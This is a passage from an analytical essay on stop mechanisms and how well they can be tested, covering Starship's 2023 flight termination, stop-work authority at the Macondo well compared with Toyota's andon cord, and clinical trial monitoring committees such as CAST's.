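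To prevent such shared causes, the standard requires separate batteries, cables and connectors, and as much physical distance between the strings as the vehicle allows. An exception that matters for Starship lets a range approve a single destruct charge, provided that separate devices can set it off from both ends. Two strings that end in the same charge don't protect against that charge being too weak, and neither do two charges sized with the same mistaken calculation.

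*Margins* are allowances for conditions worse than expected. For a rocket that has flown fewer than three times, engineers add 11°C to the predicted temperatures and 4 decibels to the predicted vibration, which is about two and a half times the power. Electronic parts go through three times as many hot and cold cycles in qualification as in acceptance. A part that survives these tests will probably survive a flight if the predictions were roughly right. Before a new rocket's first flight, engineers have no earlier flights of the whole vehicle to check the predictions against.

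Analysis covers faults that tests would rarely produce, such as a bent connector pin or a flipped bit in memory. The standard also calls for a *breakup analysis* of where a failing vehicle is likely to break up, so that designers can place the termination equipment where it will survive long enough to fire. Starship's termination system did fire, but the rocket broke up too late.

The last evidence comes from checks at the launch site. No more than three days before launch, technicians run an end-to-end test of the installed system on its flight batteries. If the system is autonomous, they feed it simulated flights and confirm that it orders a termination whenever a flight breaks a safety rule, and at no other time. They repeat the test if someone unplugs a connector or lightning strikes. For safety, an electrical simulator replaces each *initiator*, the small device that sets off the explosive.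 The test can therefore show that enough energy would reach the initiator, but not that the initiator would set off the explosive. The Salem breaker tests also left out a part that had to work, although a rocket crew knows exactly which part its test leaves out.

| What has to happen | Evidence before launch | What engineers still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The officer or computer recognises a dangerous flight | Simulated flights, both normal and failing | The simulations resemble the failure that occurs |
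| The command reaches the initiators | End-to-end test with simulators | Nothing disturbs the system between the test and the command |
| The charges explode | Firings of samples from the same batch | The charges on board match the samples |
| The vehicle breaks up | Calculation, and any trials on test structures | A full-size rocket in flight behaves as predicted |

### The flight of 20 April 2023

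Starship lifted off from Boca Chica, Texas, with 33 engines on its booster. *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust) reports Elon Musk's account that the rocket lost steering 85 seconds into the flight. It later began to tumble, with its two stages still attached. According to the local news site MyRGV (2023), the rocket exploded over the Gulf of Mexico 3 minutes and 59 seconds into the flight.

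Foust writes that controllers sent the command, but the FAA (2023), in its letter closing the investigation, says that the onboard safety system issued it. SpaceX also said that the command was automatic, and that all the detonators fired as expected. The vehicle then stayed in one piece for roughly 40 seconds by most accounts, though Musk put it at nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023).

The charges may not have caused the rocket's final breakup. Musk said that its fall into lower, thicker air had probably helped, and that the system needed a much longer *detonation cord*, the explosive line that cuts the tanks open. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company who studied the video frame by frame, saw venting just after three minutes that may have marked the charges going off. That autumn, O'Callaghan pointed out that there was no official public account of how the system should have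 worked or exactly what went wrong.

At 500 metres a second, a speed chosen only for illustration, a rocket that took 40 seconds to break up would travel 20 kilometres in that time. Ranges plan for some delay, and the Range Commanders Council notes that a slower system may restrict the paths a rocket is allowed to fly, because the range has to act while the rocket is further from anyone it could hurt. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second, in which the same rocket would travel 125 metres, but this limit covers only the time from the command to the "termination action". If that means firing the charges, a system could meet the limit and still leave the rocket intact.

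The result of the April flight depends on what counts as a success. If the detonators only have to fire, the system had one success in one trial, which is consistent with any failure rate up to 95%, at 95% confidence. If the vehicle has to break up promptly, the system had one failure in one trial, which rules out failure rates below 5% at the same confidence. The standard allows a failure rate of 0.1%. One flight can't establish the true rate, but a system that met the standard would have had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on its first use.

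The stricter score is the right one, because a detonator that fires on time does not by itself protect the public from the rocket. Starship's system completed the first three of the five steps of a stop: it detected the danger, decided to end the flight and sent the command. It failed at the fourth step, where the stop has to take effect. Most pre-launch checks cover the command and its delivery, because a crew can exercise those parts without losing the rocket.

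### The repair and the evidence for it

SpaceX conducted its own investigation of the accident under its licence, with FAA oversight. Its report of 21 August 2023 listed 63 corrective actions. The FAA (2023) announced on 8 September that these included further analysis and testing of the flight safety system, along with changes to the rocket, the launch pad and the company's design reviews. The original licence covered a single launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the actions that affected public safety. The FAA could hold back the next flight until it had seen evidence of the repair, which put it in a stronger position than if it had to ask for evidence while flights continued.

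Musk had said in April that the system would need to be requalified. By mid-September SpaceX was installing a new termination system on the second Starship, according to Kathy Lueders, the company's general manager for the programme. SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability, SpaceNews reported. Garcia thought more explosive would solve the problem and called it about the easiest one to fix. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, had never seen such a long delay and thought it should cause great concern. Both can be right, since an easily repaired fault may still show that the original tests missed something basic. The FAA's letter contains no test results for the new charges and sets no maximum time between command and breakup, so an outsider cannot tell from it how well the repair works.

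Starship flew again in November 2023. Later flights test the repair only if the termination system fires while the vehicle is still intact. A flight that goes to plan is evidence only that the system does not fire without cause. If a rocket explodes by itself, the charges may not fire before it breaks up. Even a real termination is a weak test at low altitude, because Musk said the extra cord was needed particularly at high altitude.

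The new charges also had no record of firing in flight, so most of the evidence for the redesigned system has to come from ground tests. For each firing in flight, engineers would need to record the altitude and the time from command to breakup, because if they recorded only that the detonators had fired, the April 2023 termination would have counted as a success.

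## Workers' authority to stop: the Macondo well and Toyota's andon cord

*Stop-work authority* allows any worker, whatever their rank, to halt a job that looks dangerous. In principle, work stops if just one person in a crew notices a hazard. BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the main companies at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, all had such programmes on 20 April 2010, but the crew carried on with the job and the well blew out. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

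Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power through the *andon cord*, which they pull to report a problem and can stop the line. Unlike most stop controls, the cord has a long record of use, so it offers a chance to study whether people who make small stops every day are likely to make a large one when they need to.

### What the US rule requires

In October 2010, US regulators first required offshore oil companies to run a safety management programme, and in April 2013 they added stop-work authority. The current text, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, gives all personnel the "responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work or decline a task when there is imminent danger. Imminent danger means any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

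Anyone who receives a stop order must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, because abandoning a half-finished job on a well can be dangerous. Work may resume only when the person with *ultimate work authority*, who makes the final decisions on the facility, decides that the danger is over. The company must put that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

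Section 250.1930, which sets out these duties, requires companies to train new workers in the procedure, include it in the hazard analysis for each job and review it at safety meetings. Companies must keep records of the training and reviews for two years. The section doesn't require them to practise stopping work or to count stops. An independent auditor examines the whole safety programme every three years, but a company could have perfect training records even if no one had ever stopped a job. The written decisions to resume work could supply a rough count of stops, but it would leave out cases where a worker raised a doubt and a supervisor talked them out of it.

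The promise of no reprisal is also harder to keep offshore than in a single company. Contractors make up an estimated 80% of the workers who drill and complete offshore wells, according to CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), while the oil company is responsible for running the safety programme. A contractor's employee may fear reprisal from a supervisor at either firm, or worry that the oil company won't want the same crew again.

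The CSB had recommended that workers on each offshore facility elect safety representatives who could issue an enforceable stop-work order. *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations* (Barab, 2017) reports that the board withdrew this proposal in November 2017 by three votes to one, along with a call for measures against retaliation. According to the CSB (2017) summary, the decision was partly legal, because authority over offshore workers' safety and health lay with the department that runs the Coast Guard, not with the offshore regulator. The CSB also said that existing rules already gave everyone the authority to stop work without fear of reprisal. This second reason is weak, because all three companies at Macondo had stop-work programmes in 2010 and the right's existence on paper was never in doubt.

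### The misread pressure test

On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon's crew were preparing to leave the well, which they had sealed at the bottom with cement. Until then, the weight of the drilling fluid had held back the oil and gas. The crew planned to replace much of that fluid with lighter seawater, which would be safe only if the cement held.

A *negative pressure test* checks this in advance. The crew lower the pressure inside the well, as the seawater would, and watch the gauges. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays low. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas may be getting in.

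The crew could take readings from the drillpipe and from the *kill line*, a narrower pipe that runs from the rig to the wellhead. The readings should have been consistent because both pipes were connected to the same well, but they were not. CSB's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) treats the discrepancy as a case study in how people make decisions and communicate. BP's own investigation concluded that BP and Transocean staff had wrongly accepted the test, according to Safety+Health's *BP releases Deepwater Horizon inspection report*.

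The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, noted that nobody tried to bleed off the pressure in the drillpipe at the end of the test, which would have been a further check. The pressure should have stayed down afterward if a little trapped fluid had caused it, but would have returned if the reservoir was feeding it.

Of the 126 people on the rig, 79 worked for Transocean, 25 for other specialist contractors, 14 in catering and only eight for BP, two of whom were visiting managers. All of them had formal authority to stop the job, but only the few who saw the pressure gauges and understood the readings had grounds to object.

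A federal panel listed the crew's failure to stop work after multiple hazards and warnings as a contributing cause of the blowout. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that the panel also found no evidence that crew members knew about the multiple anomalies of 19 and 20 April. These findings are hard to reconcile, because people can hardly be expected to act on a pattern they never saw. Stop-work authority allowed everyone to stop the job, but it did not ensure that anyone knew about all the anomalies.

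Money may have mattered too. The well was $58.34 million over its original budget, and testimony from John Guide, BP's wells team leader, suggested that BP evaluated him partly on his success in cutting costs. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* reports that when a contractor suggested an extra cleaning run that day, Guide questioned whether the "million dollar flush run" was needed and asked, "How does this get us to sector leadership?" The exchange is good evidence of cost pressure, but it concerned a different operation and does not establish that money influenced anyone's reading of the pressure test.

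A simple model helps to separate fear of reprisal from failure to see the danger. Suppose a worker thinks that the job is dangerous with probability *p*. A needless stop would cost the worker *r*, perhaps in a manager's anger or a lost contract, and letting a dangerous job continue would cost the worker *h*. Stopping is the better choice for the worker when

ph > (1 − p)r, or p > r/(r + h).

If *h* is 99 times *r*, the worker should stop whenever *p* exceeds 1%. Halving *r*, the loss from a needless stop, lowers that threshold to about 0.5%. Protection from reprisal therefore helps people who have a nagging doubt, but it does nothing for someone who believes the test has been passed and puts *p* near zero.

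The people who accepted the test at Macondo were mostly risking their own lives, so *h* was very large. Fear of reprisal is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they accepted it, and the federal panel's finding about what the crew knew supports this. Fear could still have discouraged others from voicing doubts.

The National Academies found that data from the rig went to shore, but that apparently no one in authority at BP's offices or at the regulator had to examine the test results and give an opinion before work went on. A BP well site leader did speak to an engineer ashore, in a conversation the CSB examined as another case study, but the engineer did not have to clear the next step. Stop-work authority lets work go on unless somebody objects, whereas a *hold point* makes it wait until somebody approves. An ambiguous test result is much more dangerous under stop-work authority, because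 the job continues if people are confused or say nothing.

### Why the blowout preventer did not seal the well

The crew's kill switch was the *blowout preventer*, a stack of valves on the seabed at the top of the well. It included an *annular preventer*, which squeezes a rubber ring around the drillpipe, and *pipe rams*, which close steel blocks around it. The last resort was the *blind shear ram*, whose blades were meant to cut through the pipe and seal the well.

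According to the CSB's technical analysis, the crew tried to close the upper annular about six minutes before the first explosion, but it did not seal. They also activated a *diverter* to send the rising oil and gas away from the drill floor. The diverter could send the flow either overboard or into a tank that separates gas from drilling fluid, and it was preset to the tank. That setting was normal during drilling and avoided dumping oil-based fluid into the sea, but in the emergency the flow overwhelmed the tank within moments and gas spread across the rig.

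At about 9:47 p.m. the crew closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well. But oil and gas had already passed the preventer and kept rising towards the rig. The first explosions came at about 9:49. A few minutes later someone pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig from the well, but there was no sign that it worked.

The explosion had probably cut the power, communication and hydraulic lines to the preventer. Losing all three should trigger the *deadman*, a last-resort system that automatically closes the blind shear ram without any order from the rig. The CSB concluded that the deadman most likely fired. But the crew's one successful stop, closing the pipe ram, had created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the drillpipe, which probably made the pipe buckle. On this account, the blades met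 the pipe off centre, punctured it and cut only part of the way through, and the well began to flow again.

Other investigators have proposed different sequences. Some thought the blades might not have closed until 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. The CSB had more complete test data than most earlier inquiries, but it presented its version only as the most likely one.

The deadman had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, either of which could close the blades. Both were miswired. The fault in the blue pod had drained a battery and left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, two coils that should have worked together to open a valve were wired to oppose each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both coils powered. The CSB believes that it opened only because another flat battery disabled one of the coils.

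When engineers tested the pods after the accident, neither completed the deadman sequence correctly. The yellow pod's valve would not open, although it had probably opened during the accident. A test with different battery conditions can therefore give the opposite result from the real event.

At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the deadman. The CSB found that the two pods' faulty wiring could not have passed the manufacturer's factory acceptance tests, but no investigation established when or how the pods were miswired. Finding the mechanical problems would have required still other tests.

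| Fault or condition | Effect | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Miswired blue pod with a drained battery | The pod could not start the deadman sequence | Run the sequence with that pod alone, on its own batteries |
| Opposed coils in the yellow pod's valve | The valve stays shut if both coils have power | Power both coils together and check that the valve opens |
| Drillpipe off centre | The blades could not cut it fully | Cutting trials with the pipe off centre |
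| 6⅝-inch drillpipe, used in all the rig's drilling except on 20 April | The blades could not reliably cut it | Cutting trials on that size of pipe |

The last fault had no effect on 20 April, but it made the blades unreliable for nearly all of the drilling. Testing the wiring or valves would not have revealed it.

The industry and its regulator later called for tests of the deadman, but the CSB warned that similar faults could still go undetected. A test that checks only whether the blades close can pass with one pod dead, just as Salem's manual trip could pass a test with one of its two devices stuck. Testing each pod separately would solve that problem, but it would not show whether the blades could cut a buckled pipe.

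### What a pull on the cord does

A pull on Toyota's cord usually calls for help, though newspapers often describe it as stopping the line. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) describes the sequence. The worker signals a problem, and a team leader arrives within the time left for that worker's task. The car keeps moving while they try to fix or contain the fault. If they can't do so before the car reaches a fixed position, the line stops.

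When a worker pulls the andon cord at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a light identifies the workstation and a tune alerts the team leader, according to Gemba Academy, a manufacturing training company. The plant builds a car every 55 seconds, so the leader has less than a minute to respond. If nobody solves the problem in time, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to be sure that the fault justifies a stop or persuade anyone to allow one.

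Tierney's Detroit News article *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, apparently from about 2004, reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,500 times a shift and that the line stopped for a total of six to eight minutes. That is under 2% of an eight-hour shift. If a typical stop lasted 30 seconds, an assumption for illustration only, the line would have stopped 12 to 16 times, or about once every 150 to 200 pulls.

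Toyota's managers worry when the line runs without interruption. Gary Convis, who managed the Georgetown plant, told Tierney that running the line at 100% was a problem because "life isn't (perfect) like that". Taiichi Ohno, the engineer most associated with Toyota's production system, said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. On an assembly line, it soon becomes clear which is more likely. Workers fit thousands of parts each day and some are bound to be wrong, so a week without cord pulls is strong evidence that people have stopped reporting problems.

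A high number of cord pulls may mean that workers feel free to speak up, or that engineers keep failing to remove a known fault, so managers need to know what the pulls were for. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) notes that a fast response to the same problem every day still leaves improvement work to do.

By contrast, a supervisor at a General Motors plant in Oshawa, near Toronto, told Tierney that workers had pulled the cord 17 times a day and that the plant was aiming for six. Tierney pointed out that this target might encourage workers to look less hard for faults. But the plant had won a North American quality award in 2003, so a low number of pulls doesn't prove that a plant builds bad cars.

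### Two thousand pulls against two

A comparison of Toyota and Ford has done much to spread the idea that workers who rarely use a stop are afraid to. In a BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) wrote that each week workers pulled the cord 2,000 times at Toyota's Georgetown plant and twice at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. He blamed "generations of mistrust" between Ford's workers and managers. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) brought the comparison to a wide audience of manufacturing specialists.

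The BBC article gives no source or counting method for either number. Its Georgetown figure is also much lower than two others. The weekly figures below assume two shifts a day and five days a week.

| Plant | Reported pulls | Pulls per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,500 a shift | 25,000 | Tierney |
| Toyota, Georgetown | 5,000 a day | 25,000 | Gemba Academy, from Toyota's virtual tour |
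| Toyota, Georgetown | 2,000 a week | 2,000 | Schifferes |
| GM, Oshawa | 17 a day | 85 | Tierney |
| Ford, Dearborn | 2 a week | 2 | Schifferes |

The BBC may have counted a single line, or somebody may have written "week" instead of "day". The BBC is unlikely to have counted only the pulls that stopped the line. Two thousand stops a week would be 200 a shift, and with six to eight minutes of stopped time per shift, each stop would last only about two seconds.

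The direction of the comparison is probably right, since even GM's well-regarded Oshawa plant had a tiny fraction of Georgetown's pulls by any of these counts. The ratio of a thousand to one is unreliable because none of the figures adjusts for the number of workers or vehicles, and plants may differ in what they count as a pull. If Tierney's figure for Georgetown and Schifferes's for Dearborn are both correct, the ratio is over twelve thousand to one.

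Mistrust is also an incomplete explanation. Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who studies Toyota, told Lean Blog's author, Mark Graban, that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the Dearborn plant opened. Ford had created team leaders who were free to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance staff then compared the plant with one in Kentucky that built the same trucks without team leaders, and said they would eliminate the role if it did not prove its value. Liker believed the Dearborn approach would have worked given time, but said he could not prove it.

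According to Liker, the old relationship between workers and managers still mattered, but so did the threat to the people who were supposed to respond when a worker pulled the cord. Without them, nobody comes, and workers soon stop pulling it. A low number of pulls can therefore result from futility as well as fear of reprisal, and a promise of no reprisal addresses only the fear.

It is unclear whether things later improved at Ford. In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Graban reported that former Ford staff mostly described an improvement under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, and then a decline. But almost all of them had left between 2003 and 2008, so they were describing most of that period from outside. Graban acknowledged this and asked to hear from people who had stayed.

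### From small stops to a large one

Frequent pulls are some evidence that a plant is ready for a larger stop. They show that workers notice and report faults, and that someone receives the signal and comes. A plant where nobody answers the cord for a loose seatbelt is unlikely to respond well to a more serious warning. A lack of small stops where small faults are common is therefore quite strong evidence of trouble.

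The reverse inference, from small stops to large ones, is much weaker. A worker who has pulled the cord a hundred times has shown that they will delay production by a few seconds with the company's approval. That does not establish that they would halt a million-dollar job against a senior colleague's opinion. Thousands of pulls also can't be used to estimate a failure rate for large stops, because large stops are a different kind of trial.

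The faults also differ in how easy they are to recognise. A misplaced clip is visible and familiar, and the team leader can check it on the spot. The pressure readings at Macondo were open to interpretation, and the people closest to them misinterpreted them. Reporting obvious faults does little to prepare workers to recognise ambiguous ones. It also doesn't test the heavy equipment. More conversations about safety on the rig would not have revealed the faulty wiring in the blowout preventer.

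One can object that the comparison is unfair to the rig because the costs and stakes differ so much. Toyota can afford thousands of pulls because most cost almost nothing, but a drilling company could not halt a well every few minutes. A rig crew that stopped at every odd reading would also create new hazards. On this view, a well-run rig should have few stops, and comparing its count with Toyota's is a mistake.

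The objection is right about the counts. But the higher cost of a needless stop comes with a far higher cost of failing to make a necessary one. Suppose, for illustration, that a stop costs $1 million and a blowout costs $10 billion. If the stop would prevent the blowout, it is worth the money whenever the chance of a blowout exceeds 1 in 10,000. The company should then want a stop on slight evidence, even if calling it would harm the worker in ways the company's calculation leaves out.

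Toyota also deliberately limited how much raising a concern would disrupt production. The team leader and the fixed position let a worker raise a doubt without halting production, while the automatic stop prevents others from ignoring it. A rig could have a similar arrangement for its most dangerous steps. A worker who saw two gauges disagree would call a named engineer, and the next step would wait until the engineer had explained the readings, which would usually take minutes.

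A company could test that arrangement with a seeded case in a simulator. An instructor would give a crew conflicting pressure readings and a plausible but wrong explanation from a senior colleague, then record whether anyone stopped the job. US rules require realistic drills for emergency response and evacuation, but those drills begin once the emergency is obvious. The Macondo crew needed to stop earlier, while the pressure test still looked successful to the people in charge of it.

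## Clinical trial monitoring committees

While a drug trial is running, most people involved must not know which treatment is ahead. If doctors knew, they might choose or treat their patients differently and spoil the comparison. But somebody has to check whether the drug is killing people, so an outside group called a *data monitoring committee* reviews the results as they accumulate and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

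Like the AI review board in the first section, these committees rarely object. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), their most frequent advice is to continue the trial as designed. The lack of an objection can still be good evidence if a rule fixed in advance defines what would have made the committee object.

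### Who sits on the committee and who decides

The monitoring committee is usually appointed by the trial's *sponsor*, the company or agency responsible for the trial, or by its steering committee. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and the committee should include a statistician. The FDA says that members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. The FDA acknowledges that strict independence can exclude the researchers who know the field best.

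The sponsor's staff may attend open sessions on matters such as recruitment. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed sessions, where they compare the treatment groups' results. A written charter sets the meeting schedule, the data members will see and the advice they can give. The members should agree to the charter before the first analysis, and ideally before the first patient joins.

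The monitoring committee only advises, and the sponsor decides whether to end a trial. Stop authority therefore stays with the organisation that wants the treatment to succeed. Public sponsors can keep this authority too. In *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns*, a US protocol, the committee makes recommendations but the directors of two government research programmes decide whether to halt the trial. A company would find it hard to hide a safety warning, because the FDA requires sponsors to investigate such advice as a possible reportable finding and asks them to report all safety recommendations.

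The committee's secrecy is also temporary. The FDA can ask for the minutes once the trial ends, and it recommends that sponsors keep the data behind each interim analysis. An inspector could then check the committee's advice by repeating the analysis, which is the strongest kind of test in the auditors' ranking.

FDA rules require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites studies that found committees in 29% of protocols approved in three countries from 2000 to 2003 and in about 40% of trials on a US register. The FDA's 2024 guidance on these committees would replace a 2006 version, but the agency still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

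### A safety rule with known error rates

Suppose that a charter tells the committee to recommend stopping if four or more of the first 20 patients on a drug have a serious reaction. If each patient has the same independent chance *p* of a reaction, the chance that the trial continues is the chance of three reactions or fewer:

P(continue) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3.

| True rate of serious reactions | Chance that the rule stops the trial | Chance that the trial continues |
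|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10% | 13% | 87% |
| 15% | 35% | 65% |
| 25% | 77% | 23% |
| 40% | 98% | 1.6% |

The trial is about 4.4 times as likely to continue if the true rate is 5% as if it is 25%. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should therefore put the chance of the lower one at 81% if the trial continues. A stop would be much stronger evidence, since it is about 49 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

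The AI review board's chance of catching a bad system had to be assumed, but anyone can calculate the corresponding figure for a trial monitoring committee from its charter, provided that the committee follows the rule.

The advice to "continue" also doesn't show how many patients had a reaction. If none did, the evidence would favour the 5% rate over the 25% rate by 113 to 1. If three did, it would favour the 25% rate by about 2 to 1, although the rule would still let the trial go on. Readers would therefore learn much more from the count, published after the trial, than from the advice alone.

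The calculation holds only if reactions reach the committee. If clinics report only half of them, the rule catches a drug with a true rate of 25% only 23% of the time, and a trial that doesn't trigger the rule is just 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at 25%. The committee therefore needs data that people with an interest in the trial have not filtered.

In practice, this separation is often partial. *Stopping the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study Early for Efficacy* describes a heart trial in which the company Searle supplied the data and an outside firm, Statistics Collaborative, turned them into reports for the committee. The outside firm could protect the analysis from Searle's influence, but it still relied on Searle for the data.

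Some committees have no planned comparison between trial groups to act on. *Ventilator-associated pneumonia prevention in the Intensive care unit using Postpyloric tube feeding*, the protocol for a Chinese trial, names an independent committee that will audit the trial regularly, but includes no interim analysis. If that committee raised no concerns, that would be little evidence about whether one group was doing worse than the other.

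### Why early looks need stronger evidence

Committees that do compare the groups usually look more than once, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect. The standard measure is *z*, the observed difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, a single look gives a *z* beyond the usual threshold of 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. In simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, applying the usual threshold at every look raised the false alarm rate above 8% with two looks and to about 11% with four.

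A *stopping boundary* prevents this by setting a stricter threshold for each look before any results arrive. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, from 1979, is one of the best known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives its formula, which for *K* equally spaced looks sets the threshold at look *k* to

z = c√(K/k).

For five looks and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, *c* is 2.04. Each p-value below, from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, is the chance that a useless drug would give a result at least that extreme at that look.

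| Look | Share of the data | Threshold for z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.0417 |

In effect, the boundary requires the same total lead at every look. A drug that must be 50 patients ahead after 1,000 patients must also be 50 ahead after 200, which is much harder.

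Pocock's boundary, from 1977, uses a p-value threshold of 0.0158 at all five looks, so it stops a trial more readily at the start. The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied both approaches to data from a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the second look, the estimated rate of progression or death in the treated group was 0.87 times that in the control group under one design and 0.88 times under the other. The trial would have continued under the O'Brien–Fleming design but stopped under the Pocock design because success looked too unlikely. Fixing the boundary in advance prevents anyone from choosing one after seeing the results.

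Critics of early stopping for benefit argue that it exaggerates how well treatments work, because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. Suppose the true effect would produce an average *z* of 3.24 at the end, giving the trial about a 90% chance of success. At the second look the average would be 3.24 × √0.4, or 2.05, but the boundary is 3.23. Any trial that stops there therefore overestimates the effect by at least 58%.

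The best reply is that strict early boundaries make such stops uncommon. In this example, only about 12% of trials would stop by the second look. Continuing for a more precise estimate would also keep some patients on a placebo after the committee had strong evidence that the drug worked. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy's *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* reports that the trial ended nine months early because propranolol clearly helped. These reasons justify stopping early, but doctors should still treat the estimated size of the benefit with caution. The FDA also advises committees to consider whether they have enough data on safety and on how long the benefit lasts.

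Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine trials that found harm, eight of which ended early. They chose these trials as case studies, so eight in nine cannot be used as a rate for trials in general.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

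In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Patients with these beats were more likely to die, so suppressing them seemed a reasonable way to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients joined the main trial only if one of the drugs had already suppressed their extra beats.

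*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a history by DeMets and Friedman, begins in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned to test only for benefit. The monitoring committee tightened that test and added a boundary for harm, although nobody expected to need it. Members described the harm boundary as advisory because they wanted to be able to use their judgment.

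The committee first saw results in September 1988, with the two groups coded as Drug X and Drug Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients and the other had 19 among 571. It could have asked which group was which, but decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the expected total, were too few to justify any recommendation. It planned to meet again in six months.

The group with 19 deaths was taking the active drugs, and DeMets and Friedman write that the result would have crossed the harm boundary. But clinics had not yet reported some deaths. Including them would have made the count 22 against 10, lowering the ratio between the groups from more than six to about two, and the result would not have crossed the boundary. The committee's caution was therefore defensible, but its decision to keep the treatment groups coded was harder to justify, because members could not know whether they were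 looking at a benefit or a harm.

In January 1989 the centre that compiled the data noticed that the gap had widened. The committee learned which group was which on 2 March and asked staff to check the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. At its meeting on 16 and 17 April, the committee recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, although the trial had recorded only about 15% of the events it was designed to collect.

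The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these counts for the two drugs:

| Outcome over an average of ten months | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 | 9 |

In the trial's final analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had either died or had a cardiac arrest and survived. Journal Watch (1991) reported all 89 as deaths, but doctors had revived eight of them.

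The harm would have been easy to miss without the placebo group. The trial's designers had expected 11% of patients to die suddenly over three years. At an even rate, that would be about 22 of the 730 patients in ten months. Observers with only that forecast would have compared the 33 events with 22, instead of with the 9 on placebo, and might have blamed the excess on sicker patients.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the drug companies' earlier databases covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of the danger. The databases covered more patients than CAST had on the two drugs, but they were much weaker evidence of safety because heart patients also die without these drugs. The FDA notes that only a comparison between treated and control groups can show whether a drug has raised the rate of such events.

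### The third drug and the public warning

Moricizine stayed in the trial because it had caused few events and the early results slightly favoured it. At a press conference on 25 April 1989, the chairman of the trial's steering committee said that "there was no concern about the third drug", Pink Sheet reported. There had been too few events to justify that assurance.

The investigators redesigned the study to compare moricizine with a placebo during the first two weeks as well. The earlier trial had given every patient an active drug in that period, so it had no placebo group against which to compare early deaths. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in those two weeks. The committee asked for the treatment codes this time, but voted to continue because the result had not crossed the stopping boundary and the estimates were uncertain. In July, the committee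 recommended stopping, as the count had reached 15 against 3 and the chance of eventually showing a benefit in the main study had fallen below 10%.

The committee's 1989 advice took effect in the trial, but its public announcement caused a dispute. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking encainide or flecainide. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, described doctors' anger that their patients had heard the news from newspapers and television before the doctors had any details. The Ohio State Medical Association considered an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform doctors first. Maloney also questioned whether the trial's design was adequate and what its results meant for patients unlike those in the study.

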